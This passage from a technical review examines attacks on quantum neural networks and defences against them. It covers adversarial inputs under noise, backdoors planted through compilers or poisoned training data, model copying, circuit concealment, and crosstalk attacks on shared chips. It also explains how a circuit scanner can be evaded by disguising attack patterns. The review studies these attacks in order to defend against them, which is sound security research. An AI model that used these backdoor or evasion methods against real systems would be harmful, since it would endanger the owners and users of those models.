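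In the one-qubit classifier with a trained angle of 20°, an input of 50° has a 67% probability of class A. The noisy certificate doesn't cover this input, but the attacker would still have to change it by 20° to reach the decision boundary. That distance is the same at any noise level below p = 1, because (1−p)cos(x + θ) always changes sign at x + θ = 90°.

Du and colleagues prove that depolarising noise never changes the predicted class when shots are unlimited, however many classes there are. A fixed model therefore has the same adversarial inputs with and without this noise.

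Their simulation is consistent with that. They attacked a classifier that distinguishes two kinds of iris and reported the results for one flower. Without noise, the classifier gave that flower's correct class a probability of 58.9%. The last column of the table shows their results with the noise removed using the formula in step 1.

| Noise p | Stated limit on the change, τ | Certified? | Correct class after the attack | Same altered input without noise |
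|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.02 | Yes | 53.0% | 55.9% |
| 0.1 | 0.02 | No | 57.1% | 57.9% |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | No | 49.4% | 48.8% |

The noiseless model would have given the same answer in all three cases. The experiment didn't include an attack on a noiseless model, which would have shown this. The direct argument guarantees this flower's classification against changes of up to 0.089, while the certificate at p = 0.5 guarantees it only up to 0.047. In the first row, the attack also lowered the noiseless probability by three percentage points, more than a trace distance of 0.02 allows, so the attack was probably stronger than stated.

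### Limited shots

With a limited number of shots, noise makes the model's answers less predictable, which hurts both attackers and owners. Suppose the one-qubit classifier uses 100 shots, and an attacker has pushed an input's score from the correct side of zero to −0.1. Without noise, the model still classifies this input correctly about 16% of the time by chance. At p = 0.9, the score shrinks to −0.01 and the model is right 46% of the time. The same noise also reduces accuracy on an unaltered input with a score of 0.3, which the model classifies correctly almost always without noise but only 62% of the time with it.

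The owner can restore the original reliability by using more shots, but this also makes the attack effective again. In Du and colleagues' iris test, the first altered input in the table was misclassified with 50 shots but classified correctly with 500 and 5,000.

*Adversarial Learning in the Quantum Era* suggests that noise could also make attacks harder to design by hiding the gradients attackers use to find damaging changes. Depolarising noise shrinks those gradients by a factor of 1−p but leaves their direction unchanged. An attacker who measures them on the machine therefore needs more shots, but one who has the model's parameters can calculate them on a simulator instead.

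### Other kinds of noise

Damping can move the boundary between classes, and unequal damping can reverse which class scores highest. For example, amplitude damping with γ = 0.1 moves the one-qubit classifier's boundary from 90° to about 96°, away from inputs in class A and towards those in class B. Du and colleagues note that damping satisfies a similar privacy bound for single qubits, but such a bound doesn't prevent the boundary from moving.

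In *Quantum Neural Networks under Depolarization Noise*, Winderl, Franco and Lorenz (2023) tested whether noise protects models in practice. They simulated amplitude-encoded classifiers on several datasets, including irises, handwritten digits and medical records, and altered the inputs before encoding. Noise did not improve robustness with several classes. With two classes, it helped only against larger changes, typically once accuracy had fallen below 50%, which is worse than guessing.

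Because they simulated unlimited shots, depolarising noise on the whole state couldn't have changed a fixed model's answers. The small benefit must have come from something else, such as training with noise or unequal noise on different qubits. A later review by Franco and colleagues, two of whom had worked on this test, still lists quantum noise among the possible defences.

Results from a real machine are more mixed. In the kill-chain experiment by Brügmann and colleagues, AQT's machine correctly classified 28 of the 50 adversarial inputs that had fooled a noiseless simulator, but also misclassified 18 of the 50 original images. Its errors evidently moved many inputs across the decision boundary in both directions.

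This is weak evidence that noise protects a model, because the team picked easily disturbed images and calculated the adversarial inputs without including the machine's noise. An attacker who measured gradients on the machine, or had a good model of its errors, might find inputs that work better.

### Adding randomness on purpose

An owner could add random gates instead of relying on the hardware's noise, but the simplest version doesn't help. If the one-qubit classifier adds a random rotation δ to every shot, equally often in each direction, its score becomes cos(x + θ) multiplied by the average of cos δ. Small random rotations therefore shrink the score in the same way as depolarising noise and leave the boundary at 90°.

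Randomness protects a model only if it changes the decision boundary or hides it from the attacker. Randomised smoothing, a classical method that Winderl and colleagues used for comparison, adds random noise to the training inputs so that the model learns a smoother boundary. Unlike depolarising noise after training, this can change which inputs the model gets wrong.

Winderl and colleagues also describe a theoretical study by Huang and colleagues in which random rotation gates improve robustness. Another proposal, by Gong and colleagues, makes the attacker's gradients vanish, but it assumes that the attacker disturbs a state already inside the quantum circuit, which excludes an attacker who alters an ordinary image before encoding. Nowmi and colleagues considered testing randomised encoding but found that the extra gates made their circuits too deep to simulate. The added depth could also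 be a problem on real hardware, because deeper circuits accumulate more ordinary noise.

### Poisoned models under noise

Nowmi and colleagues tested several attacks besides QTrojan on their simulated models, which had 2 to 50 layers and classified MNIST digits or Android malware (the AZ-Class dataset). They trained the models without noise, then tested them with depolarising noise of p = 0.01 on the gates. The table shows accuracy before any attack, with and without noise.

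| Layers | Angle encoding, MNIST | Angle encoding, AZ-Class | Amplitude encoding, MNIST | Amplitude encoding, AZ-Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 66.0% → 59.2% | 49.8% → 47.0% | 50.7% → 9.9% | 40.1% → 5.1% |
| 5 | 68.0% → 45.0% | 52.3% → 22.4% | 70.3% → 9.5% | 48.1% → 5.0% |
| 10 | 83.6% → 23.6% | 54.8% → 4.9% | 79.8% → 10.1% | 55.0% → 4.8% |
| 50 | 76.9% → 9.9% | 32.4% → 5.2% | 92.6% → 9.7% | 67.0% → 4.8% |

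Random guessing would score 10% on MNIST and about 4% on AZ-Class, so noise made every amplitude-encoded model almost useless. The encoding is the likely cause, since depth made no difference. Writing 512 arbitrary numbers into nine qubits takes about 500 CNOTs by the standard method, and at 1% error per gate, fewer than one run in a hundred would avoid every error. The models also had a classical layer trained on noiseless scores. Once noise shrank the scores, this layer could give nearly the same answer for every input. Retraining it on noisy scores might recover some accuracy.

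One of the attacks, QUID, corrupts training labels. The attacker knows how the model encodes its data and gives each poisoned example the label of the class whose encoded state is furthest away. Under noise, poisoned amplitude-encoded models keep a larger share of the clean models' accuracy, from which Nowmi and colleagues conclude that noise weakens QUID against them. But that share overstates the protection, because the clean models' accuracy had collapsed. The table shows this for MNIST models with half the labels poisoned. Its last two columns are the reported shares multiplied by the clean models' accuracies. Those clean models were trained on a smaller set than the models in the previous table.

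| Layers | Share of clean accuracy kept, no noise | Share kept, with noise | Actual accuracy, no noise | Actual accuracy, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.26 | 0.78 | 12% | 14% |
| 10 | 0.19 | 0.71 | 12% | 12% |
| 50 | 0.18 | 0.63 | 15% | 10% |

The poisoned models were close to guessing with or without noise. QUID's reported success rate rose with noise in 15 of the 18 amplitude-encoded settings without a defence. But a model that is guessing makes the attack look successful, so these results can't show whether noise strengthens or weakens the attack.

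The researchers also tested a backdoor designed by Huang and Zhang. The attacker trains a similar model, uses it to find a small pattern that pushes inputs towards the target class, and adds that pattern to training examples from that class without changing their labels. On MNIST with amplitude encoding and 30% of the target class poisoned, the attack success rate with noise was 100% at two layers and 96% at ten. At 50 layers, noise reduced it from 98% to 7%, but the model was useless at that depth.

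Nowmi and colleagues explain that the backdoor is part of the trained parameters, so it should last as long as the model works. But in one of their experiments, a ten-layer, angle-encoded malware classifier with half the target class poisoned kept its clean accuracy under noise, while the backdoor's success rate fell from 63% to 4%. In a two-layer, angle-encoded digit classifier with 10% of the target class poisoned, noise raised the success rate from 10% to 91%.

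The amplitude-encoded results also have an inconsistency. The two-layer digit model with 30% poisoning had a clean accuracy of about 44% under noise, compared with 18% for the model without a backdoor. A backdoor shouldn't protect a circuit from gate errors, so the two tests may not have applied the noise in the same way. Nowmi and colleagues say the cause needs further study.

They didn't test evasion attacks under noise because the simulations would have required too much computation. Their experiments therefore can't confirm or refute the protection that Du and colleagues claim.

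### Copying a model through noisy answers

An attacker can also copy a model by sending it inputs and training a substitute on the outputs. In *QuantumLeak*, Fu, Yang and Chu (2024) studied this attack on IBM machines, with an attacker who saw only the output probabilities. They first tried CloudLeak, a method for copying classical models, using 6,500 queries and a substitute with the same circuit as the original. It produced an acceptable copy of a noiseless model, but when the outputs came from a noisy machine, the copy's accuracy was up to 10.15% below the original's.

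QuantumLeak reduces the effect of the noise in several ways:

- It spreads its queries over three rounds, eight hours apart, so that they don't all depend on the machine's condition at one time.
- It trains several substitutes on random samples of the answers and combines their predictions, which averages out some of the errors.
- It can use the Huber loss, which gives large errors less weight than a squared loss does, so a few very wrong answers have less influence on training.

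The copies were 4.99% to 7.35% more accurate than CloudLeak's. The method should work best against errors that vary between queries. If a miscalibrated gate pushes every answer in the same direction, all the substitutes learn the same mistake.

*Adversarial Learning in the Quantum Era* says that attackers can use noise patterns to improve their copies, whereas the method that Fu and colleagues describe only limits the damage from noise. The review also cites work by Kundu and colleagues in which copies reached up to 99% of the original's accuracy under realistic noise.

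Noise therefore makes a model harder to copy, but this protection is probably shrinking as hardware improves. Fu and colleagues list a two-qubit gate error of 2.44% for IBM's Auckland machine, about 15 times the median on ibm_pittsburgh. An owner could add noise to compensate, but customers would also get worse answers. If the thief's copy is small enough, it can run on a noiseless simulator, where the thief can calculate adversarial inputs using noise-free gradients.

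## How can users check or conceal circuits that others compile?

Users can compare a compiled circuit with the original on their own computer, which exposes any gate or angle that the compiler has changed. The comparison can't expose a backdoor that a supplier built into a downloaded model, and it becomes much weaker when users allow the compiler to approximate the circuit. Concealing a circuit is harder than checking it, because whoever runs the circuit needs a working version. Many published methods hide a circuit only from the compiler, and researchers have tested few of the methods on learning models.

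### Comparing the circuit before and after compilation

Equivalence checking tests whether two circuits have the same effect on every state. An ordinary computer combines one circuit with the inverse of the other. If the circuits match, their gates cancel and leave the identity, apart from an overall phase.

In the one-qubit classifier with an input of 50° and a trained angle of 20°, the original rotation is RY(70°). If the compiler preserved this rotation, applying RY(−70°) after the compiled circuit returns every state to where it started. If the compiler instead replaced the input and returned RY(150°), a rotation of 80° is left over. Under BQSKit's distance measure, two one-qubit circuits that differ by a rotation of δ are sin(δ/2) apart, which is 0.64 here.

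Checkers avoid multiplying out the matrices of whole circuits by working through the original and compiled circuits together. If the compiler has turned a CNOT into a CZ with single-qubit gates around it, the checker applies those gates and then the inverse of the CNOT, which brings the product back to the identity before the next step. *Verification of Quantum Circuits*, from the Munich Quantum Toolkit, a collection of open-source design software, explains that the identity takes up very little memory in the usual data structures. The calculation therefore stays small as long as the product stays close to the identity.

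Burgholzer, Raymond and Wille applied equivalence checking to Qiskit's compilation flow in *Verifying Results of the IBM Qiskit Quantum Circuit Compilation Flow* (2020). *Verifying the Results of Quantum Circuit Compilation Flows* reports checking circuits of tens of thousands of gates within seconds. Finding a difference can be even quicker. The group at the Technical University of Munich says a single simulation run is often enough, which makes sense because most inserted gates change the result for almost any starting state.

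Circuit depth and width still limit what can be checked. *Manjushri* (2026) compared two checkers on random circuits. An existing tool, ECMC, succeeded almost every time on 32 and 64 qubits up to a depth of 50 layers, but struggled at some depths on 128 qubits. Manjushri's own checker was reliable up to about 38 layers. These circuits used a small set of fixed gates, whereas the gates in a trained QNN have arbitrary angles, so a QNN of the same size could be harder to check.

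An exact equivalence check would catch a replaced input, a Hadamard gate before measurement, or a gate that acts only on certain inputs. It would miss bad qubits, delays, cancelling pairs of SWAPs and QTrojan's dormant gates. A provider can also run a different circuit from the one that passed. Parity checks partly address this problem because they run on the machine itself, and they worked against injected gates in the SecQML study.

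Exact checks can raise false alarms too. An honest compiler may delete an RZ gate just before measurement because it doesn't affect ⟨Z⟩, but an exact check would then find that the two circuits differ. *Structure-Aware Quantum Circuit Equivalence Checking via Sparse Pauli Propagation* (2026) describes a checker that supports only trivial initial layouts, so a user would first have to undo the assignment to physical qubits. The user also has to check the labels of the results.

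*Qyantram* (2026) describes a quantum computing platform that uses a weaker check, which is fast enough to run at every compilation. The check simulates the original and compiled circuits from one starting state, using only the qubits that the circuit touches. Testing a single starting state loses little for a QNN, since every circuit starts with all its qubits in 0 and contains its own input. But the simulation also gives the model's answer, so a user who can run this check doesn't need the quantum computer for that input.

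Checking takes more computation during training because the angles keep changing. According to *Equivalence Checking of Parameterized Quantum Circuits* (2022), earlier methods had to repeat the check at every iteration. That paper and *Equivalence Checking of Parameterised Quantum Circuits* (Hong, Li and Ying, 2024) present checks that leave the angles as symbols, so a user can check the compiled template once and fill in the values locally. If a service compiles every circuit with the values already in place, each of the 80,000 circuits in the earlier training example needs its own check.

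### When the compiled circuit is meant to differ

An exact equivalence check would reject the output of an honest compiler that uses approximate synthesis. *Quantum Design Automation* (2025) calls exact equivalence overly restrictive for this kind of compilation and points to approximate checking as the alternative. An approximate checker accepts any circuit within a chosen distance of the original.

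An attacker can also exploit that tolerance. At a tolerance of 0.1, a dishonest compiler can rotate the one-qubit classifier by up to 11.5°, which moves the boundary between classes by the same angle. In a QDoor attack, the honest compiler has already accepted the backdoored circuit as close enough, so a checker with the same tolerance will accept it too.

The owner of a small model can calculate something more useful than the distance. Suppose the compiler handles the trained part of the model separately, and U and V are its matrices before and after compilation. The most that compilation can change ⟨Z⟩ for any input is the largest eigenvalue, ignoring its sign, of

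U†ZU − V†ZV.

In the earlier example, where the compiler deletes a controlled rotation of 16°, the largest possible change in score is 0.28, which matches the shift from +0.14 to −0.14 that activates the backdoor. Any input that scores further than 0.28 from the boundary keeps its class. The calculation is easy for eight qubits because the matrix has only 256 rows. It can't distinguish a planted difference from an unintentional one, but it shows whether the tolerance is small enough for the model.

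### Compiling locally, testing and retraining

Users who compile circuits on their own computers don't have to trust a compilation service. Local compilation requires little beyond computing time, but users still have to trust the compiler package and the machine's published calibration data. Compiling with a tight error budget should also stop QDoor from activating, but it adds two-qubit gates. The provider can still recompile a locally compiled circuit before running it.

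A user can also test the model for backdoors, using the compiled version in case the backdoor works like QDoor's. *Backdoor Threats in Variational Quantum Circuits* describes two detectors:

- QSentry groups a QNN's measurement results and flags inputs whose results stand apart. Its F1 score, which combines missed triggers and false alarms, was 75.8% when 1% of the data was poisoned and 93.2% at 10%. If misses and false alarms were equally common, the lower score would mean that QSentry missed about a quarter of the triggered inputs and that a quarter of its alarms were false.
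- TrojanNet is a classical neural network that looks for suspicious gates. It classified 98.8% of circuits correctly, but these were optimisation circuits rather than QNNs, and it had learned from examples of circuits with Trojans.

QSentry can find a trigger only if the data contains one, so it is better suited to monitoring a model in use than to a customer's tests on clean inputs. TrojanNet misses backdoors hidden in the angles of an otherwise normal circuit, as in QNBAD. The survey suggests testing models under different noise conditions and on several machines, which would be more likely to reveal such backdoors but take more machine time.

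Retraining a downloaded model changes the angles that QDoor and QNBAD depend on. A pass over 100 examples on IBM hardware would cost about $9,400, based on the earlier estimate of $94,000 for 1,000 examples. A model small enough for a simulator costs far less to retrain. It's unclear how much retraining would be enough to remove the backdoor, because clean examples don't contain the trigger, so training on them doesn't directly penalise the backdoor. Retraining also leaves QTrojan's gates in place.

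### Inserting gates and undoing them later

A user can hide a circuit's function from a compiler by adding gates before compilation and cancelling them afterwards. The one-qubit classifier applies RY(50°) for the input and RY(20°) for the trained angle, which gives a score of 0.34.

1. The user picks a secret angle of 110° and adds RY(110°) in front. It merges with the encoding, so the compiler receives RY(160°) and RY(20°). This circuit has a score of −1.
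2. The compiler returns a circuit that rotates the qubit by 180°.
3. The user puts RY(−110°) in front of it. The total rotation is 70° again, and the score returns to 0.34.

If the secret angle is random, the RY(160°) reveals nothing about the input. The trained 20° is still visible, so the user would have to mask it with a second secret rotation and undo it at the end of the circuit. Both gates are easy to mask because they are at the edge of the circuit. A gate in the middle is harder to mask, since the compiler may merge the mask with neighbouring gates or move other gates past it.

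*OPAQUE* (2025) hides phase angles behind a secret key, which is relevant to QNNs because their trained values end up in RZ gates. For a four-qubit adder, it added 16 dummy phase gates to the original nine and increased the depth from 12 layers to 17. *OPAQUE* doesn't hide which qubits interact. *CLOAQ* (Langford, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) hides the types of selected gates as well as their angles.

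Both the one-qubit example and OPAQUE restore the original function before the circuit runs, so the provider can read it. The user can instead leave the added gates in place and correct the results afterward. If the user adds an X gate just before measurement, the machine returns a score of −0.34 and the user reverses the sign. Raj (2025), in *Quantum Opacity, Classical Clarity*, tested a similar classical correction on five standard algorithms. The total variation distance (the trace distance between two distributions) between the hidden and correct results was above 0.5.

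Kundu and Ghosh (2024) object in *STIQ*, a paper on a different defence, that an attacker could try every combination of X gates or find clues to the right one in the results. The objection is particularly strong for classifiers. A four-qubit QNN has only 16 possible patterns of flips, and anyone with a few labelled examples could see which pattern gives accurate answers.

### How much concealment survives compilation

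Compilers remove redundant gates, so they can also remove gates added as a disguise. In *Evaluating Quantum Circuit Protection Methods After Compilation*, Muyleang, Hour and Han (2026) measured how well protection survives compilation. They tested three kinds of inserted gates from the ObfusQate package; ECQCO, an encryption scheme; and Q-MaskCut, their own combination of known techniques. They compared the structure of the compiled circuits with and without protection, on a scale from 0 for no difference to 1 for nothing in common. They then compiled each circuit a second time, as a provider might.

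| Method | Difference after one compilation | Difference after a second compilation | Mean time per run | Can the provider read the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0 | 0.05 | 15.4 µs | Yes |
| Inverse gates | 0.98 | 0.98 | 310.3 µs | Yes |
| Composite gates | 0.21 | 0.23 | 15.6 µs | Yes |
| Delayed gates | 0.23 | 0.26 | 15.5 µs | Yes |
| ECQCO | 0.39 | 0.40 | 9.5 µs | Mostly no, but neither can the user |
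| Q-MaskCut | 0.88 | 0.42 | 6.8 µs for the longest piece | Mostly no |

Inverse gates survived but made circuits 7 to 112 times slower. The ECQCO figures cover only the 14 of 23 circuits that its software could handle. Muyleang and colleagues couldn't decode its results with the software supplied by ECQCO's developers. They contacted the developers but had received no reply when they wrote the paper.

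Q-MaskCut flips the results with a secret key, adds two decoy qubits, and cuts the circuit into pieces that the user recombines on an ordinary computer. It also fills idle time with pulses after compilation, but a second compilation removes most of them. Its main drawback is the extra runs it needs. One cut replaces a circuit with seven smaller ones, so the earlier training pass would grow from 80,000 circuits to 560,000. On the real ibm_marrakesh machine, protecting 23 circuits took 18.5 times as many shots as running the originals.

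None of the 23 circuits was a QNN. Muyleang and colleagues acknowledge that a provider could identify the decoys from correlations in the results and that Q-MaskCut can't detect a provider that alters them.

### Splitting a circuit between compilers

In split compilation, the user cuts a circuit into two parts, sends each to a different compiler, and joins the compiled parts. Neither compiler receives information about how the qubits in the two parts connect. *TetrisLock* (2025) first adds a random circuit and its inverse, then cuts along a jagged boundary so that the two parts interlock.

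Splitting can also make the final circuit longer, because neither compiler can simplify gates across the boundary. In the earlier three-qubit ring, a cut between the two CNOTs that would otherwise cancel would leave six two-qubit gates instead of four.

The original security argument assumed that an attacker with both parts would have to try every way of connecting them. For ten qubits there are 10! ≈ 3.6 million ways. Zhang and Liu (2025), in *Security Evaluation of Quantum Circuit Split Compilation under an Oracle-Guided Attack*, showed that an attacker can often do much better with access to a working copy of the whole circuit:

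1. The attacker finds groups of qubits in the second part that interact only among themselves.
2. By running the first part backwards, the attacker works out two inputs that differ only on a chosen set of connections between the parts.
3. The attacker sends both inputs to the working copy. If only one group's outputs change, the chosen connections lead to that group.
4. The attacker tries the possible orders within the group on a simulator until the outputs match.

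If the ten qubits form five pairs, finding the pairs takes at most 95 tests, and each pair has only two possible orders. In noisy simulations of logic circuits with 4 to 15 qubits, the number of queries remained small and grew roughly in proportion to the depth of the second part.

For the attack to work, the attacker must know the order of the qubits in the first part and be able to prepare any input state. A customer of a prediction service can usually choose only an ordinary input, such as an image. Zhang and Liu also cut their circuits between layers, so they didn't test TetrisLock's jagged boundary.

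QNNs usually entangle all their qubits, which leaves a single group and removes the shortcut. This protects small models little, because an eight-qubit circuit has only 40,320 possible connections. An attacker could try them all on a simulator and compare the results with the answers to a few ordinary queries.

Liu co-wrote both TetrisLock and the attack paper, which partly reassesses that defence. The attack paper recommends putting only a few layers in the first part and the rest in the second. That makes the connections harder to recover, but it gives one compiler nearly the whole circuit. Zhang and Liu later worked on CLOAQ, which hides gates and angles instead.

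### STIQ

Kundu and Ghosh designed STIQ to protect a QNN from the provider that runs it. The user trains two QNNs together so that each gives misleading answers alone but their average is correct. If y₁ and y₂ are their outputs and y is the correct label, training minimises

C((y₁ + y₂)/2, y) + λD(y₁, y₂).

C measures the error of the combined prediction, D measures how similar the two outputs are, and λ sets how strongly training penalizes that similarity. For example, the first QNN might give three classes probabilities of 0.48, 0.06 and 0.46, and the second might give 0.04, 0.52 and 0.44. The third class doesn't have the highest probability in either output, but it does when they are averaged, which gives 0.26, 0.29 and 0.45.

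The table gives accuracies for four-class tasks. The simulated models had eight qubits and the ones on real hardware had four.

| Test | Ordinary QNN | First QNN alone | Second QNN alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits, simulated | 98.3% | 22.6% | 37.6% | 98.3% |
| FashionMNIST clothing, simulated | 95.6% | 36.6% | 42.6% | 95.9% |
| Japanese characters, simulated | 88.3% | 43.3% | 27.3% | 89.3% |
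| Letters, simulated | 92.3% | 30.6% | 27.0% | 93.3% |
| Letters, IBM Kyoto | 89% | 40% | 20% | 88% |

Kundu and Ghosh put the overhead at up to twice the computation of an ordinary QNN. A large λ also reduces accuracy. In one clothing test, the combined accuracy fell from 90.6% at λ = 0.1 to 81.3% at λ = 0.9.

STIQ allows one provider to host both QNNs, but that provider could average their outputs. STIQ is safer with two providers that don't cooperate, though even then low accuracy doesn't prove that a stolen QNN is useless. A four-class model that always gives equal probabilities has a loss of 1.39, whereas the two models for classifying digits had losses of 5.35 and 2.92. They were confidently wrong, which suggests that their outputs still contained information about the right class. A thief with some labelled examples might be able to train a small classical layer to correct those outputs.

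STIQ doesn't protect the inputs or the training data, and each provider can still see the design of the QNN it runs.

### Blind quantum computation

Blind quantum computation hides the data and the computation from the machine that performs it. In a common version, the user prepares single qubits in secret random states and sends them to the server, which entangles them and measures them at angles the user specifies. Each angle includes a secret shift, so the instructions look random to the server. The user corrects for the shifts in later instructions and in the results.

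This offers much stronger secrecy than adding gates does, but the user needs a device that prepares qubits and a link that carries them intact. Muyleang and colleagues note that current cloud services don't offer the necessary quantum communication.

*Private Delegated Quantum Computing for User-Level and Industry-Level Settings* (2024) describes a related protocol for a three-qubit QNN. The user applies the rotations that contain the data and weights, encrypts each qubit with random X and Z gates, and sends it to the server, which applies the CNOTs. In each shot, qubits have to travel between user and server nine times before the last two CNOTs, or about 26,600 times over 2,952 shots. The user also has to hold and control two qubits at once.

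Quantum homomorphic encryption lets a server compute on encrypted qubits. *Reverse Delegated Training and Private Inference via Perfectly-Secure Quantum Homomorphic Encryption* (2026) simulated its use in training QNNs and making predictions. Kundu and Ghosh consider this kind of encryption impractical in the near term because of its overhead.

### Which defence addresses which attack?

| Defence | Attack it addresses | Whom the user must still trust | Tested on a learning model? |
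|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence checking | Gates or angles changed by the compiler | The checker's author, and the provider to run the checked circuit | Some methods are designed for variational circuits |
| Local compilation with a tight error budget | A dishonest compilation service; QDoor | The compiler's author and the provider | Indirectly: QDoor often worked less well with tighter budgets |
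| QSentry | Triggered inputs | The provider to return true results | Yes, on QNNs |
| TrojanNet | Added gates | Whoever supplies its training examples | No, on optimisation circuits |
| Retraining | Backdoors in trained angles | The circuit's designer, the compiler and the provider | Effect on QDoor and QNBAD unclear |
| Inserting gates and removing them | Theft by the compiler | The provider | No, on other algorithms |
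| Split compilation | Theft by the compiler | The compilers not to cooperate, and the provider | No; the attack on it used logic circuits |
| Q-MaskCut | A provider reading the circuit and its answer | The provider to run the circuits honestly | No, on 23 other circuits, including on real hardware |
| STIQ | Theft by the provider | The two providers not to cooperate | Yes, in simulation and on IBM machines |
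| Blind quantum computation | Theft of the model or data by the provider | The maker of the user's own quantum device | A related protocol exists for a small QNN |

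## How can a run be protected from deliberately induced noise?

A provider can protect a model from other users' crosstalk by giving it the whole chip. If users share the chip, the provider can leave spare qubits around the model and add pulses that cancel the unwanted coupling. On a real IBM machine, combining spare qubits and pulses restored a small circuit to about the fidelity it had without an attack. These measures don't help a customer whose provider is dishonest, but that customer can test for extra noise or spread the work over several machines. Error correction would suppress much of the noise, but dishonest compilers could still tamper with circuits, and attackers would have new control software to target.

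### Running alone

Exclusive use of a chip is the simplest defence against crosstalk from other users' circuits, and most customers already have it because providers generally don't offer multi-tenancy. It leaves hardware idle, though, which on IBM Prague was about two thirds of the chip.

A customer who has the whole chip can still be attacked. Deshpande, Xu and colleagues point out in *Design of Quantum Computer Antivirus* that a software library the customer downloads can hide a harmful circuit. For example, a library for encoding images could add repeated CNOTs on the unused qubits beside the model, and the customer would submit them with the model as one job. Inspecting the compiled circuit would reveal these gates.

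### Spare qubits and changing positions

If several users share a chip, the provider can leave idle qubits between them. Harper and colleagues found in simulations that distant attacks did less harm. They also found that a wider gap made the results less variable, but even a small gap left a significant part of the chip unused. A gap also doesn't guarantee protection. Kumar and colleagues reduced a circuit's fidelity from five steps away by running many CNOTs in parallel on IBM Hanoi.

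A provider that knows where crosstalk is strong can leave smaller gaps. Harper and colleagues trained a neural network to place circuits, using 500,000 random circuits of up to five qubits and rewarding placements with high simulated fidelity. For one four-qubit circuit, Gicev and colleagues report that fidelity rose from 0.49 to 0.99. This comparison overstates the network's advantage, because the baseline filled the chip's qubits in numerical order, while ordinary compilers already use calibration data to avoid bad qubits.

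An attacker who knows the placement rule may be able to predict where a victim's circuit will run. Random placement removes that advantage. Gicev and colleagues describe a simulation of neutral atoms in which a "moving target" defence raised fidelity from about 0.875 to 0.995. Varying the placement also hinders spying. Choudhury and colleagues used crosstalk to identify circuits from a collection of 336 with 85.7% accuracy. They recommend varying both placement and compilation so that one circuit can produce many crosstalk patterns.

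Random placement can put a model on bad qubits, so the provider should choose only among regions that meet a quality limit.

### Cancelling crosstalk with extra pulses

Dynamical decoupling reverses an unwanted rotation halfway through. In the earlier example, a neighbouring qubit in state 1 turned the one-qubit classifier's qubit by 180° about the z axis in 10 µs, which changed the score from −0.17 to +1. If the user applies one X gate after 5 µs and another after 10 µs, the qubit turns 90° one way and 90° back, so the score stays at −0.17.

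The cancellation fails if the neighbour changes state at the same moment as the pulse. If the attacker holds the neighbour in 0 for 5 µs and then flips it to 1, a rotation of 90° remains and the score is 0.41, which gives the wrong class. An attacker who knows when the pulses occur could therefore work around them. Engineers face a similar problem with accidental crosstalk, and Gicev and colleagues describe methods that pulse neighbouring qubits at different times.

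The same pulses weaken an attack that uses delays. In the two-class example, a wait of 0.2 T1 raised the second class's score from 0.10 to 0.26, above the first class's 0.20. With an X gate halfway through the wait and another at the end, relaxation pushes the second class's score up during the first half and down during the second. It ends at about 0.07, so the first class still scores higher. A user can protect only the waits that appear in the circuit, not delays that the provider adds later.

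Mehra and Kalev, in *Towards defending crosstalk-mediated attacks in multi-tenant quantum computing*, tested decoupling and spare qubits as defences against crosstalk attacks. They ran a three-qubit Grover search on the 127-qubit ibm_brisbane, with up to 45 CNOTs on each neighbouring pair of qubits. The table shows average fidelities at two of the five positions tested. The attacker's control qubits started in state 1, and the decoupling sequence was XYXY, which alternates half turns about the x and y axes.

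| Condition | One position | Another position |
|---|---|---|
| No attack, no protection | 0.59 | 0.81 |
| No attack, decoupling | 0.67 | 0.85 |
| Attack, no protection | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| Attack, decoupling | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| Attack, spare qubits | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| Attack, both | 0.68 | 0.84 |

Decoupling improved the results even without an attack, so the second row is the fairest comparison for the combined defence. Compared with that row, the combined defence removed nearly all of the attack's effect. At some other positions, the defences differed little.

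The XYXY sequence made the circuit 15% deeper, and a simpler sequence of X gates made it 4% deeper. Spare qubits add more overhead for small circuits. A three-qubit circuit with three neighbours needs three spare qubits, which doubles the number of qubits it uses unless adjacent users share the spares.

Mehra and Kalev didn't test a learning model. Decoupling pulses go into a circuit's idle periods, so a densely packed QNN would have less room for them.

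### Scanning circuits before they run

A provider can also search submitted circuits for signs of an attack. *Towards an Antivirus for Quantum Computers* (Deshpande, Xu and colleagues, 2022) proposed counting suspicious patterns, such as a CNOT followed by a delay. In tests on IBM's five-qubit Lima machine, a plain series of CNOTs did little harm because the compiler cancelled the gates in pairs. Putting a delay after each CNOT, even one of zero length, prevented the cancellation. The success rate of a neighbouring two-qubit Grover search then fell from 87% to about 20%.

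They suggest that one CNOT with a delay is probably harmless, but that more than five or ten could be suspicious. A limit that low would probably flag many legitimate models, because scheduling normally leaves some qubits idle between gates, and one QNN that Kumar and colleagues attacked had 192 CNOTs.

The full antivirus design is more precise. It turns a circuit into a graph in which each gate is a point, and an arrow connects two gates if they share a qubit and one runs before the other. The scanner then searches this graph for the smaller graphs of ten known attack circuits. Customers who don't want to reveal their circuits can run the scanner on their own computers inside Intel SGX, a protected area of the processor. SGX signs the compiled circuit so the provider can verify that it passed the scan.

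The ten attacks were tried on IBM machines against several victims, including small QNNs for recognising handwritten digits. Deshpande and colleagues report no false alarms on their data, but Gicev and colleagues describe one, for a Bernstein–Vazirani circuit that matched an attack pattern once. Requiring several matches would have avoided it. Gicev and colleagues also say that the scanner caught every malicious circuit in the test.

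Each scan took about 250 seconds. At that rate, scanning all 80,000 circuits from the earlier training example would take 231 days on one computer. But those circuits differ mainly in their angles, so the provider could scan their shared structure once and then check only that later circuits match it.

An attacker can disguise a known pattern. Suppose the scanner looks for repeated CNOTs on one pair of qubits with only delays between the gates. Adding a rotation of a few degrees after each CNOT breaks the pattern but barely changes the pulses that disturb the victim. If the scanner ignores small rotations to catch this trick, it becomes more likely to flag QNNs, which also alternate rotations and CNOTs. Deshpande and colleagues acknowledged in their first proposal that attackers could spread patterns over different qubits, change their order or interleave them.

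Attackers can also disguise a circuit without using the pattern. Kumar and colleagues made their attack look like an ordinary optimisation circuit. The SWAP attack needs only one CNOT in the submitted circuit because the compiler adds the rest, so a scan before compilation would miss it. *Extending and Defending Attacks on Reset Operations in Quantum Computers* (2023) describes "masking" circuits that help hide an attacker who reads what the previous user left on the qubits. It also proposes a detector for these attacks that could become part of the antivirus.

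A provider could instead estimate how much each circuit would disturb its neighbours, whatever pattern it used. Harper and colleagues built a crosstalk model that could support this, but they needed 165 test circuits for each CNOT they measured. A 27-qubit IBM chip has 28 connected pairs, so measuring one CNOT per pair would take about 4,600 circuits. The provider would have to repeat at least some of them as the machine's behaviour changed.

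### Stronger resets

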